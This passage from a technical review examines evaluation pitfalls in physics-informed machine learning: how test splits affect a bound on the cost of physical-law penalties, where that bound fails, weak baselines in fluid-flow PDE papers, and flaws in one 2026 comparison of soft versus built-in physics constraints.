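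The choice of test data also matters. The figures above come from random splits, in which a test fire may have close neighbours in the training data. When Kriuk instead held out whole blocks of territory 10 degrees wide, the upper limit fell to 0.005, and the rules appeared to improve the score by 0.014. Both numbers are too small to mean much, because the proof concerns the best model of each kind, while training finds only an approximation. In 318 comparisons where one set of models contained the other, the larger set scored worse 18 times, by up to 0.022. Differences smaller than that are noise, and the true noise is probably larger, since every run used the same random seed. A builder can check for this problem by first training just two models without any rule, one with the weather data and one without. If their scores differ by less than the noise, the experiment cannot measure how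 much any rule about the weather worsens the score.

The bound extends to penalties of any weight, as long as the penalty is zero for every model that ignores the features in question. The lake rule meets this condition, because a model with no input that varies with depth predicts the same density all the way down. Many physical laws don't. For example, suppose a camera films a book lying on a table for two seconds, and a model of the book's height must follow the law of free fall. A model that ignores time predicts the height perfectly, while the closest free-fall parabola has a typical error of about 1.5 metres, so the constraint increases the error far more than dropping time as an input does. Most differential equations also fail the condition, as do conservation laws with a source, and a wrong law of these kinds can increase the error without limit. The bound also covers only data like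 the test set, so it doesn't limit how much a wrong rule can harm predictions in new conditions, or how much a right one can improve them.

### Weak baselines

An ablation compares a model with a version of itself, so it doesn't show whether the model is better than existing methods. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 76 papers that used machine learning to solve PDEs related to fluid flow and claimed to outperform a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, such as a solver that was much more precise, and therefore slower, than the comparison required. McGreivy and Hakim recommend comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and choosing a numerical method that is efficient for the problem. They also found signs that researchers seldom publish negative results, which would make the methods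 look better than they are.

The problem also affects comparisons between penalties and other methods. *Physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling for immersed boundary systems* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three models that predict the flow past a cylinder step by step, feeding each prediction back in: a data-only network, the same network with a physics loss, and the paper's own model, which has part of a numerical solver built in. The data-only network broke down quickly. The physics loss made long predictions much better, though the swirls gradually drifted out of step, and the model with the built-in solver did best. On a cylinder that rotated back and forth faster than any in the training data, the network with the physics loss also broke down.

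Two details weaken the comparison. All three models learned to predict one step ahead, while many data-only models train over several steps to stop errors from building up, and the researchers note that an earlier study did not see such a rapid breakdown. More seriously, the physics loss, as printed, omits the pressure gradient from the momentum equation. This omission may partly explain why the penalty did poorly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that soft constraints are worse than built-in ones.

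The paper reports a speed-up of about 200 times over the high-resolution solver that produced the reference data, but the model is less accurate than that solver. In the paper's tests, a solver on the model's own coarse grid had far larger errors than the model. The natural comparison would be with a solver on a grid between the two, just fine enough to match the model's error.
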